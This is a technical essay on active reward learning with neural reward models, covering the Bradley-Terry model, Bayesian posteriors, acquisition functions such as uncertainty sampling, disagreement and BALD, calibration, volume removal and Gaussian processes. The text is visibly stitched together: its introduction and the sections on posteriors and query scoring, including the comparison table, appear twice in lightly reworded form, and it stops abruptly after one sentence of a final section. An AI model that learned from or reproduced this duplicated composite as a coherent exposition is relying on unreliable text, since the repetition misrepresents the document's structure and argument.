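# Approximate uncertainty estimates in active reward learning with neural reward models

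## How active learning chooses which comparison to ask about

Reward learning tries to infer what people want from their judgements, so that nobody has to write the goal down by hand. It produces a reward model, a function that scores a robot's trajectory or a piece of text and that a later training process can use as its objective. The training data usually consist of comparisons, in which a person sees two trajectories, or two summaries of the same article, and says which is better. Comparisons are easy to give, but each answer carries at most one bit of information, and Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that asking one person thousands of such questions is often impractical. Language models require even more labelling time. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimated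 that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take about four years of full-time work.

Active reward learning tries to reduce the number of comparisons people must answer by choosing which ones to ask about. An algorithm scores each candidate comparison (a query) by how informative the answer should be for the reward model, asks a person the highest-scoring one, updates the model and repeats. The score depends on an estimate of the uncertainty that remains after the answers so far. When the reward has only a few parameters, researchers can compute this estimate almost exactly. With neural networks, they approximate it using ensembles, dropout or the Laplace method, and Zhou and Biyik call good uncertainty estimates a key challenge for large reward models. They may well be right, but a query can also be a poor choice for reasons unrelated to the uncertainty estimate, and distinguishing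 these cases requires some technical tools.

### From an answer to a posterior

Learning from a comparison requires a model of how people answer. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If the two options have total rewards $R(a)$ and $R(b)$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{e^{\beta R(a)} + e^{\beta R(b)}}$$

For a trajectory, $R$ is the sum of the reward model's outputs over the time steps. For a given $\beta$, the probability that the person prefers one trajectory depends only on the difference between the two totals. With $\beta = 1$, equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2.2 gives 0.90. $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the better option nearly every time.

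The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the reward functions $\theta$ that might describe the person. After the person gives answer $y$ to query $Q$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

$$P(\theta \mid Q, y) \propto P(y \mid Q, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Each reward function gains or loses weight according to the probability it assigned to the person's answer. The updated weights are the prior for the next question.

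For example, suppose only three reward functions are possible, all equally likely, and for one query they predict that the person will say "left is better" with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the person says "left", we multiply each prior probability of one third by the matching prediction and rescale, which gives posterior probabilities of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The last reward function is now much less likely but still possible, because a person with that reward would say "left" one time in ten.

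This example involves two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data: the learner doesn't yet know which of the three reward functions is right, and more answers will narrow it down. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the answers. If the reward function that predicts 0.5 is the true one, the person is equally likely to choose either option, however many labels the learner collects. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the features. For instance, disagreement between two annotators with opposite tastes is noise in a reward model that has no input for who is answering, but a model with that input can learn to predict it.

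### Three ways to score a query

The acquisition function is the rule that scores queries. The probability of "left" under reward function $\theta$ is $p_\theta$, and its average over the posterior is $\bar p$. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer is $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which peaks at 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero when the answer is certain. Most practical work uses one of three acquisition functions.

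- Uncertainty sampling picks the query with the largest $h(\bar p)$, that is, the one whose average prediction lies closest to 0.5.
- Disagreement picks the query with the largest variance of $p_\theta$ across the posterior (in practice, across ensemble members or posterior samples).
- Information gain picks the query with the largest $h(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[h(p_\theta)]$, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy.

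*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) introduced the last formula and named it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Its value is large when the average prediction is uncertain but each individual reward function predicts an answer with high confidence. The reason to trust it is that it equals the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior over rewards from hearing one answer.

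In the three-reward example, both readings give a gain of about 0.35 bits. Under the first, the average prediction is 0.5, so $h(\bar p)$ is 1 bit. The individual entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, and subtracting their average of 0.65 gives the gain. Under the second, the three equally likely reward functions have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The answer "left" gives a posterior of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, which has an entropy of 1.23 bits. By symmetry, the answer "right" would leave the same entropy, so either answer reduces it by about 0.35 bits.

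Both routes give the same number, but computing the drop directly takes far more computation because it requires a new posterior for each possible answer to each candidate query. Zhou and Biyik draw from a pool of 150,000 pairs, so the direct route would mean 300,000 posterior updates before each question. The formula that Houlsby and colleagues use needs only the current posterior, or samples from it. With samples, it takes the entropy of their average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions. The resulting score can be inaccurate if the samples represent the posterior poorly.

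Suppose all three reward functions predict 0.5 on another query. The average prediction is again 0.5 and its entropy again 1 bit, so uncertainty sampling scores this query the same as the earlier one. But its information gain is zero, because every reward function gives each answer the same probability and so neither answer changes the posterior. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses an extreme version of this contrast to argue against volume removal, an older rule for selecting queries when learning robot rewards. It compares a query on which every reward function gives both options equal probability with one on which half the reward functions assign a probability near 1 to one option and half to the other. The second query yields close to a full bit of information. It is also easier for the person to answer, because they have a clear preference.

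Adding two more queries to the same three equally likely reward functions shows that disagreement and information gain can part ways as well.

| Query | Predictions for "left" | Entropy of average (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.31, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.15 |

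Uncertainty sampling ranks query D last. Disagreement ranks it below C, while information gain ranks it well above C because "left" would be a surprising answer that only one reward function explains well. That answer would raise the weight of the reward function that predicted 0.31 from one third to 0.94. Variance doesn't account for how close a prediction is to 0 or 1, where a small difference in probability can be strong evidence.

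A cruder measure of disagreement counts how many reward functions favour each option and picks the query with the most even split. This ignores the strength of each preference. If two reward functions give the first option a 0.51 and a 0.49 probability of being preferred, the vote is evenly split, but the answer would carry only about 0.0003 bits of information. Houlsby and colleagues tested these rules on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Vote counting and total entropy both did poorly, while information gain did not. On many real datasets, total entropy did as well as information gain, which they took as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. Total entropy and information gain rank queries similarly when the aleatoric part is about the same for every query. Human preferences are often noisy, and some comparisons are noisier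 than others, so the choice of rule matters more in reward learning than those datasets suggest.

Information gain has critics too. The standard account treats the entropy of the average prediction as total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions as its aleatoric part, and the difference as its epistemic part. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that these measures behave incoherently in several settings and that an additive split may not be meaningful. I would not give this objection much weight when choosing queries, because the expected drop in posterior entropy is a sensible thing to maximise whether or not "epistemic uncertainty" is the right name for it.

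## How active learning chooses which comparison to ask about

Reward learning tries to infer what people want from their judgements, so that nobody has to write the goal down by hand. It produces a reward model, a function that scores a robot's trajectory or a piece of text and that a later training process can use as its objective. The judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person sees two trajectories, or two summaries of one article, and says which is better. Comparisons are easy to give, but each answer carries at most one bit of information, and Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that asking a person thousands of such questions often does not scale. Gleave and Irving (2022) estimated in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take about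 four years of full-time work.

Active reward learning tries to reduce the number of comparisons people must answer by choosing which ones to ask about. An algorithm scores each candidate comparison (a query) by how informative its answer should be for the reward model, asks a person the highest-scoring one, updates the model and repeats. The score depends on an estimate of how uncertain the reward remains after the answers so far. When the reward has few parameters, researchers can compute that estimate almost exactly. With neural networks they use approximations such as ensembles, dropout or Laplace approximations. Zhou and Biyik call good uncertainty estimates a key challenge for large reward models, and they may well be right. But a query can also be a poor choice for reasons unrelated to the uncertainty estimate, and distinguishing these cases takes some technical work.

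### From an answer to a posterior

Learning from a comparison requires a model of how people answer. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If the two options have total rewards $R(a)$ and $R(b)$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{e^{\beta R(a)} + e^{\beta R(b)}}$$

For a trajectory, $R$ is the sum of the reward model's outputs over the time steps. For a given $\beta$, the probability that the person picks one trajectory over the other depends only on the difference between their totals. With $\beta = 1$, this probability is 0.5 when the totals are equal, 0.73 when the trajectory leads by 1 and 0.90 when it leads by 2.2. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they pick the better option nearly every time.

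The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the reward functions $\theta$ that might describe the person. After the person gives answer $y$ to query $Q$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

$$P(\theta \mid Q, y) \propto P(y \mid Q, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Each reward function gains or loses weight according to the probability it assigned to the person's answer. The updated distribution is the prior for the next question.

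Suppose only three reward functions are possible, all equally likely, and the probability that the person answers "left" to a certain query is 0.9 under the first, 0.5 under the second and 0.1 under the third. If the person says "left", multiplying each prior weight of one third by the matching probability and rescaling gives a posterior of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The third reward function is now much less likely but still possible, because a person with that reward function would say "left" one time in ten.

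Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. Here it is uncertainty about which of the three reward functions is right, and more answers will reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the answers themselves. If the reward function that predicts 0.5 is the true one, the person is equally likely to choose either option in this query, however many labels the learner collects. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model class and the features. For instance, disagreement between two annotators with opposite tastes counts as noise if the reward model has no input for who is answering, but a model with that input can learn to predict it.

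### Three ways to score a query

The rule that scores queries is the acquisition function. Write $p_\theta$ for the probability of "left" under reward function $\theta$, and $\bar p$ for the average of $p_\theta$ over the posterior. Write $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the entropy of a two-way answer, which peaks at 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero when the answer is certain. Three rules recur in this literature:

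- Uncertainty sampling picks the query with the largest $h(\bar p)$, that is, the one whose average prediction lies closest to 0.5.
- Disagreement picks the query with the largest variance of $p_\theta$ across the posterior (in practice, across ensemble members or posterior samples).
- Information gain picks the query with the largest $h(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[h(p_\theta)]$, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy.

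Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) named the information-gain formula BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Its value is large when the average prediction is uncertain but each individual reward function makes a confident prediction. The main reason to trust it is that it equals the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior over rewards from hearing one answer.

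In the three-reward example, both readings give a gain of about 0.35 bits. The average prediction is 0.5, so $h(\bar p)$ is 1 bit, and the gain is this minus 0.65 bits, the average of the individual entropies (0.47, 1 and 0.47). The same gain can be calculated from the probabilities of the reward functions. Three equally likely reward functions have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The answer "left" changes their probabilities to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, which lowers the entropy to 1.23 bits. By symmetry, the answer "right" would lower it by the same amount.

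Computing the drop directly takes far more computation than the BALD form because it requires a new posterior for every candidate query and every possible answer. Zhou and Biyik draw from a pool of 150,000 pairs, so the direct route would require 300,000 posterior updates before each question. The BALD form needs only the current posterior, or a set of samples from it. Its averages may still lack a closed form, so for a logistic model of preferences, *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) uses a probit approximation and a Taylor expansion. When the score is averaged over samples, its accuracy is limited by how well those samples represent the posterior.

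If all three reward functions instead predict 0.5 on a query, the average prediction is again 0.5 and its entropy again 1 bit, so uncertainty sampling gives this query the same score as the earlier one. But its information gain is zero, because every reward function gives each answer the same probability, so neither answer changes the posterior. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses an extreme version of this contrast to argue against volume removal, an older selection rule for robot rewards. It compares a query that is a toss-up under every reward function with one where half the reward functions put nearly all the probability on one option and half put it on the other. The second query yields close to a full bit and is easier to answer, since the person has a clear preference whichever reward function is true.

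Two more queries, put to the same three equally likely reward functions, show that disagreement and information gain can part ways as well.

| Query | Predictions for "left" | Entropy of average (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.31, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.15 |

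Uncertainty sampling ranks query D last, disagreement ranks it below C, and information gain ranks it well above C. The answer "left" on query D is unlikely, but it would raise the weight of the reward function that predicted 0.31 from one third to 0.94. Variance doesn't reflect how close a prediction is to 0 or 1, where a small difference in probability can be strong evidence.

A cruder way to measure disagreement is to count votes. Each reward function counts as one vote for the option it scores higher, and the query with the most even split is chosen. Two reward functions that predict 0.51 and 0.49 split the vote evenly, though the answer would provide only about 0.0003 bits of information. This weakness showed when Houlsby and colleagues used an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, where vote counting and total entropy both did poorly. On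 many real datasets, total entropy did as well as information gain, which they took as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. When the aleatoric part is about the same for every query, ranking by total uncertainty gives much the same order as ranking by the epistemic part. In human comparisons of summaries, however, Gleave and Irving found that the aleatoric part varied a great deal between pairs.

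The standard account treats the entropy of the average prediction as total uncertainty and the average entropy of the predictions as aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between them, which is the information gain, is treated as epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that these measures behave incoherently in a number of settings, and that an additive split may not be meaningful. This objection matters less for choosing queries, because the expected drop in posterior entropy is sensible to maximise whether or not "epistemic uncertainty" is the right name for it.

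Information gain values all information about the reward equally, including information that never affects a decision. A learner could therefore gain a lot of information but little accuracy, even if its posterior is correct. The alternative is to pick the query that most reduces the expected loss on the final task. Houlsby and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually the ultimate goal, but it takes a lot of computation and requires knowing the task in advance.

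Batches cause a similar problem. Retraining a neural network after every answer is slow, so practitioners often select the few top-scoring queries at once. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that this amounts to adding up their individual scores, which ignores overlap between queries. For example, asking query A twice has a summed score of 0.71 bits, but the two answers together provide only 0.57 bits, even if the person's second answer is a fresh draw. If the pool contains many near-duplicates, a batch can therefore fill up with variants of one question, even with an exact posterior.

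### The pool and the random baseline

Most experiments select from a pool, a fixed set of unlabelled queries. $N$ trajectories yield $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so 550 trajectories give more than 150,000. Researchers often start from a dataset that people have labelled in full, hide the labels, and reveal each one only when the algorithm selects its query. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but it also limits what selection can achieve, because the best query in the pool may be much less informative than one that someone constructed. Gleave and Irving raise this caveat about their own test, in which the algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one with the highest score, collecting up to 4,096 labels in total.

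Query selection is judged against a random baseline, which is the same learner trained with the same number of labels on randomly picked queries. One active method can beat another simply because its reward model fits better on any data, so only the gap between a method's active and random versions measures the effect of query selection.

With a Gaussian process, a flexible model whose posterior is comparatively easy to approximate, information gain can clearly outperform random queries. Houlsby and colleagues tested it on three artificial datasets, eight standard classification datasets and three preference tasks built from regression data, and reported significant improvements over random queries in both classification and preference learning. In some runs the method did badly on its first few queries, which the researchers suspected was because the model overfits when it has little data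 and so selects odd points. They suggested picking the first few queries at random.

A tie with the random baseline is harder to interpret than a win. Gleave and Irving got such a tie and list three possible causes: the epistemic uncertainty estimate may be poor, the acquisition function may turn a decent estimate into a bad score, or the queries in the pool may all be about equally informative. In the last case, no method could beat random selection by much, even with a better posterior.

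### Why good calibration is not enough

One common check on an uncertainty estimate is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a model is calibrated if, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 turn out right. Confidence here means the probability of the favoured answer, so for a comparison it runs from 0.5 to 1. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight the gaps by bin size:

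$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them confidence 0.9 and gets 48 of those right, and it gives the other 40 confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right. Its calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their day were badly overconfident, and that greater depth and width made this worse. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

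Choosing queries, though, requires ranking them correctly by epistemic uncertainty, especially at the top of the pool, and calibration does not test this. In the earlier example, the predictions were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for query A, and 0.5 three times for query B. An approximate posterior could reverse this pattern, so that its samples disagree on B and agree on A, while its average prediction remains 0.5 on both. Expected calibration error depends only on average predictions and labels, so it would be the same as for the true posterior. Yet information gain and disagreement would both select B, and the learner would use its label on a comparison whose outcome is random. Conversely, an ensemble whose disagreement scores are ten times too small on every query understates its uncertainty but still selects the same queries as an ensemble with correct scores.

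Gleave and Irving found that the average predictions of their language reward models were well calibrated. To test the estimates of epistemic uncertainty, they trained an oracle model on the full set of human labels, used it to label the data for new ensembles, and checked whether the ensemble members disagreed most where their average prediction was furthest from the oracle's. The rank correlation reached 0.36 at best, which accounts for about 13% of the variance. This is somewhat indirect evidence about query selection, since a single answer would not always fix a large error, but it shows that an ensemble with well-calibrated predictions can still rank its errors poorly.

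A more direct test measures how much information is lost by using the approximation. Houlsby and colleagues took the query that an approximate posterior ranked first, computed its true information gain by extensive sampling, and compared that with the gain from the best query in the pool. On a cancer dataset, an approximation called expectation propagation lost about 7.5% of the available gain, and the Laplace approximation lost about 42%. These figures come from one dataset and one kind of model, and a query with 58% of the best possible gain may still be much better than a random one. The test also needs a near-exact posterior for comparison, which is practical to compute for small models but takes a great deal of computation for neural networks. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, studies that did compute one for neural networks confirmed that approximations requiring little computation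 often differ from it substantially.

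## Choosing queries with a nearly exact posterior over linear rewards

When a reward has only four to six parameters, a computer can sample its posterior accurately enough for the samples to guide every choice of query. Experiments of this kind come mostly from robotics, and they are a useful test because a poor uncertainty estimate is unlikely to explain a poor choice of query.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, tried to learn how a person wants a car to drive. Each query shows the same simulated scene twice. The other car behaves identically both times, while the person's car follows a different trajectory. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features:

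$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = \sum_i w_i\,\Phi_i(\xi)$$

The researchers chose five features by hand: closeness to the edge of the road, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road and closeness to the other car. Only the five weights $w$ are unknown. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that trajectory $A$ is preferred to trajectory $B$ is $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot\varphi})$, where $\varphi = \Phi(A) - \Phi(B)$ is the difference in their features. The five numbers in $\varphi$ are therefore enough to describe a query to the learner.

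The prior is uniform over weight vectors $w$ with length at most 1. Sadigh (2017) justifies this limit in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation covering the same method, by noting that lengthening $w$ does not change which trajectory has the higher reward. But a longer $w$ makes the person more likely to pick that trajectory, because the length of $w$ plays the same role as $\beta$. The prior therefore also limits how consistent the person's choices can be.

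### What "nearly exact" means

Write $I_i = +1$ if the person preferred the first trajectory in query $i$ and $-1$ otherwise. Inside the ball, the posterior after $n$ answers is

$$p(w \mid I_1,\dots,I_n) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+e^{-I_i\,w\cdot\varphi_i}}$$

The right-hand side is easy to compute for any particular $w$. The constant that makes it integrate to 1 is harder to compute, but Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't require it. The Metropolis algorithm starts at some $w$, proposes a small random step to $w'$ and computes the ratio of the posterior density at $w'$ to the density at $w$, in which the unknown constant cancels. It takes the step if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise takes it with probability equal to the ratio. Over a long run, the share of time it spends in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. This posterior is log-concave, so it has no separate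 peaks where the walk could get stuck.

"Exact" here means correct up to sampling error, given the features, the prior and the model of how people answer. That error can be noticeable. In experiments from 2019, Bıyık and colleagues represented the posterior with 100 samples, so the standard error of an average prediction could be as large as 0.05 even if the samples were independent.

To speed up sampling, Sadigh also replaces the Bradley-Terry probability with $\min(1, e^{I\,w\cdot\varphi})$. For three weight vectors that give the chosen trajectory a reward 2.2 higher than, equal to, or 2.2 lower than the other trajectory's, Bradley-Terry gives the person's answer probabilities of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10, while the replacement gives 1, 1 and 0.11. Both make the first vector about nine times as likely as the third, but the replacement makes the first and second equally likely. *Batch Active Learning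 of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses the same replacement, so even this reference case contains some approximation.

### Volume removal and the identical pair

Sadigh and colleagues chose queries by volume removal. For each possible answer, the algorithm multiplies the probability of every weight vector by the probability that the vector assigns to that answer. It doesn't rescale these products, so they sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removes. The algorithm then asks the query that removes the most volume in expectation. The 2017 version instead maximizes the volume removed by whichever answer removes less.

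The total left after answer $q$ is just $\bar p_q$, the average probability of that answer, so the expected volume removed is

$$\sum_q \bar p_q\,(1-\bar p_q) = 1 - \sum_q \bar p_q^{\,2}$$

With two possible answers, both this quantity and the 2017 version are largest when each answer has an average probability of 0.5. For pairs, volume removal therefore ranks queries exactly as uncertainty sampling does and has the same weakness.

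Queries A and B from the earlier table show how the weakness arises. The answer "left" removes half the volume for both queries. On A, most of the removed volume comes from the reward function that assigns "left" the lowest probability, so the posterior changes. On B, every reward function assigns "left" a probability of 0.5, so each loses half its weight, and rescaling returns the weights to what they were before the answer.

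An identical pair is an extreme case of B. If a query shows the same trajectory $K$ times, every weight vector gives each option a probability of $1/K$, and the expected volume removed is $1 - 1/K$. No query with $K$ options can score higher, because the sum of squared probabilities is never below $1/K$. Bıyık and colleagues used this to prove that the identical query is a global optimum of volume removal, although its answer gives the learner no information. They argue that the method works in practice because its optimisation problem has many local optima, and a solver usually stops at one that is more informative than the global optimum.

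The proof depends on answer probabilities that add up to 1, as they do under Bradley-Terry. If the score used Sadigh's replacement likelihood instead, an identical pair would remove no volume, since $\min(1, e^0) = 1$. Whether the flaw appears can therefore depend on which likelihood an implementation uses.

Near-identical pairs are the more practical problem. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that is unsure how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 m/s possible. A rule that chooses queries to halve this range will compare 4.9 with 5.1 m/s, which the user can't tell apart.

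Letting people answer "about equal" partly fixes the problem. In the model that Bıyık and colleagues use, a person facing two identical trajectories gives this answer 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. Because the three answers are not equally likely, the identical pair is no longer the optimum. But it still removes a volume of 0.64, against a maximum of 0.67, so maximizing volume removal does little to avoid it.

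### How volume removal performed

Sadigh tested volume removal on a simulated user with known weights $w^*$. The measure was alignment, the average cosine of the angle between $w^*$ and samples from the posterior:

$$m = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{w \cdot w^*}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w^*\rVert}\right]$$

Alignment starts at 0 under the uniform prior and reaches 1 when every sample points in the true direction. A single vector with a cosine of 0.9 is still about 26 degrees off. Alignment compares only weights, so an error in a weight that barely affects the car's behaviour lowers it as much as an error that causes a crash.

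One baseline drew two weight vectors from the current posterior, computed the best trajectory for each and had the user compare the two trajectories. This is a stronger baseline than random trajectories, which Sadigh considered too weak. A second baseline used volume removal but picked from a fixed set of queries, while the main method searched the continuous space of trajectories. The main method beat both in paired t-tests ($t = 122$ and $t = 35$), although a t value doesn't measure how many questions it saved.

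Sadigh also ran a version in which the algorithms could pick any feature difference $\varphi$ without finding two real trajectories that produce it. Active selection still helped, but continuous search no longer outperformed the fixed set. A fixed set covers five-dimensional feature differences well but covers the much larger space of trajectories poorly. The pool of candidate queries therefore clearly affected learning, even with the same posterior.

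The method also came with a guarantee. Ignoring sampling error and failures of optimisation, choosing one query at a time removes at least $1-\varepsilon$ times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it asks $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many questions. Three times as many questions are enough for 95%. But an identical pair also removes a lot of volume, so the guarantee has little bearing on learning, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) concede in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They also correct their earlier claim that information gain has a similar guarantee. The proof would require that no set of further answers could make a query more informative, and information gain doesn't have this property.

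### Information gain with the same sampler

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain in four simulated environments: a linear dynamical system, a driving task, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a goal around an obstacle. For each environment, they drew 100 random weight vectors of length 1, simulated people who answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, and let both rules choose from 500,000 queries made from random actions. Both rules used the same posterior sampler, so any difference in learning came from the acquisition function.

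Information gain learned significantly faster in all four environments, with or without the "about equal" option. Bıyık and colleagues give the gap as alignment curves and not as a number of questions saved. They do count how often the simulated people chose the option with the lower true reward. These are the average numbers of wrong answers per run when "about equal" was not available:

| Environment | Features | Volume removal | Information gain |
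|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | six state values | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Driving | lane position, speed, heading, distance to other car | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Tossing | distance thrown, height, flips, distance to basket | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Fetch | distance to goal, height above table, distance to obstacle, speed | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Information gain led to between a third and a half fewer wrong answers than volume removal, with the largest reduction among the early questions. Adding an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers further under both rules, to between 1.1 and 1.7 per run for information gain and between 2.0 and 2.8 for volume removal. But information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random queries did. Most of the gap between the two rules exists because volume removal selects hard questions.

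Information gain also outperformed volume removal when the researchers searched the continuous space of trajectories in three of the environments, so the fixed pool doesn't explain the result. Volume removal did worse even with a good posterior. Someone who paired it with a neural network and got poor results could easily have blamed the network's uncertainty estimate.

The study with real people had similar results. Fifteen participants answered questions about driving and tossing in simulation, and twelve answered questions about a task with a physical Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks ($p < 0.005$). In driving and tossing, they also reported significantly fewer information-gain pairs that they could not tell apart, and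 they preferred the final trajectory that the robot computed from the information-gain weights ($p < 0.05$). The samples are small. The researchers also had participants first rank the features in plain language to make their answers more consistent, so people outside a laboratory might fit the model less well.

An exact posterior also helps a learner decide when to stop. If each query carries a penalty measured in the same units as information gain, Bıyık and colleagues show that the learner should stop once no query's information gain exceeds its penalty. This rule requires information gain to be accurate in absolute terms. A learner using scores from the earlier ensemble, which were ten times too small, would stop far too early.

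### From linear rewards to Gaussian processes

A linear reward is easy to learn partly because it excludes many possible preferences. Sadigh's speed feature, for example, is the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit. A weight on this feature can represent how much a person cares about driving at the limit, but not a preference for driving slightly below it.

A Gaussian process removes this restriction by putting a prior directly on the reward function. It treats the rewards of any set of trajectories as jointly Gaussian, with a covariance $k(\xi, \xi')$ that is high for similar trajectories. Setting the covariance to $\Phi(\xi)\cdot\Phi(\xi')$ gives the linear reward with a Gaussian prior on its weights. If the covariance instead decreases smoothly with the distance between $\Phi(\xi)$ and $\Phi(\xi')$, the reward can rise and then fall as speed increases, so the learner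 can learn a preferred speed from the answers.

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), Biyik, Huynh and colleagues proposed Gaussian process regression as a middle course. They argue that some existing methods require highly structured models, such as linear rewards, while less structured ones require very large amounts of data.

The extra flexibility makes inference less exact. Comparisons make the posterior over rewards non-Gaussian, so practitioners usually approximate it, often with the Laplace method or expectation propagation. On the cancer dataset that Houlsby and colleagues used, the Laplace method lost far more of the available information gain than expectation propagation. The flexibility also requires more computation. With $n$ comparisons between different trajectories, the standard calculation handles a matrix with $2n$ rows and takes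 time that grows with the cube of $n$, so ten times as many comparisons take about a thousand times as long. Biyik and colleagues give the computation needed to refit such models as one reason to ask questions in batches.

### What breaks with more parameters

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call preference-based learning very inefficient because it tries to learn a continuous, high-dimensional function from binary answers. Placing one weight in one of ten equally likely intervals takes about 3.3 bits, and a binary answer gives at most one bit, so five independent weights need at least 17 answers and a thousand need at least 3,300 or so. A neural network can have millions of parameters. It can predict well without precise values for all of them, but the posterior over most of them will stay wide, and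 the learner has to represent that uncertainty somehow.

Sampling is harder when the reward model is a neural network. Each Metropolis step evaluates the likelihood of all the answers so far, which takes one short dot product per answer in the linear case but requires a network to process both trajectories in full. A network also has more parameters, so the random walk needs more steps to explore the space. And because a network's posterior is not log-concave, the walk can stay near one peak for a very long time. Sampling only the last layer avoids much of this difficulty, but it treats the earlier layers as known.

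Many parameter settings also fit the answers equally well. Some of these compute the same function, since a hidden layer with 10 units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing its predictions. Missing these copies doesn't harm query selection, because information gain depends only on the predictions. The purpose of the posterior is to capture settings that agree on every answer so far but disagree about other trajectories, and a sampler that stays near one peak can miss them.

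The prior becomes hard to interpret as well. In the driving task, a uniform prior over directions means that, before any answers, no preference for particular features or trade-offs between them is considered more likely than another. An engineer can judge whether this is reasonable. A Gaussian prior on every weight of a network also implies some distribution over reward functions, but hardly anyone can say which driving preferences it makes likely. With few answers, the prior largely determines where the posterior is wide, so even an exact posterior could lead to strange questions if the prior is unreasonable.

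### What an exact posterior leaves out

The simulated people in these experiments had rewards that were linear in the same features the learner used. This is a fair way to compare acquisition functions, but it can't show what happens when the features or the model of the person are wrong.

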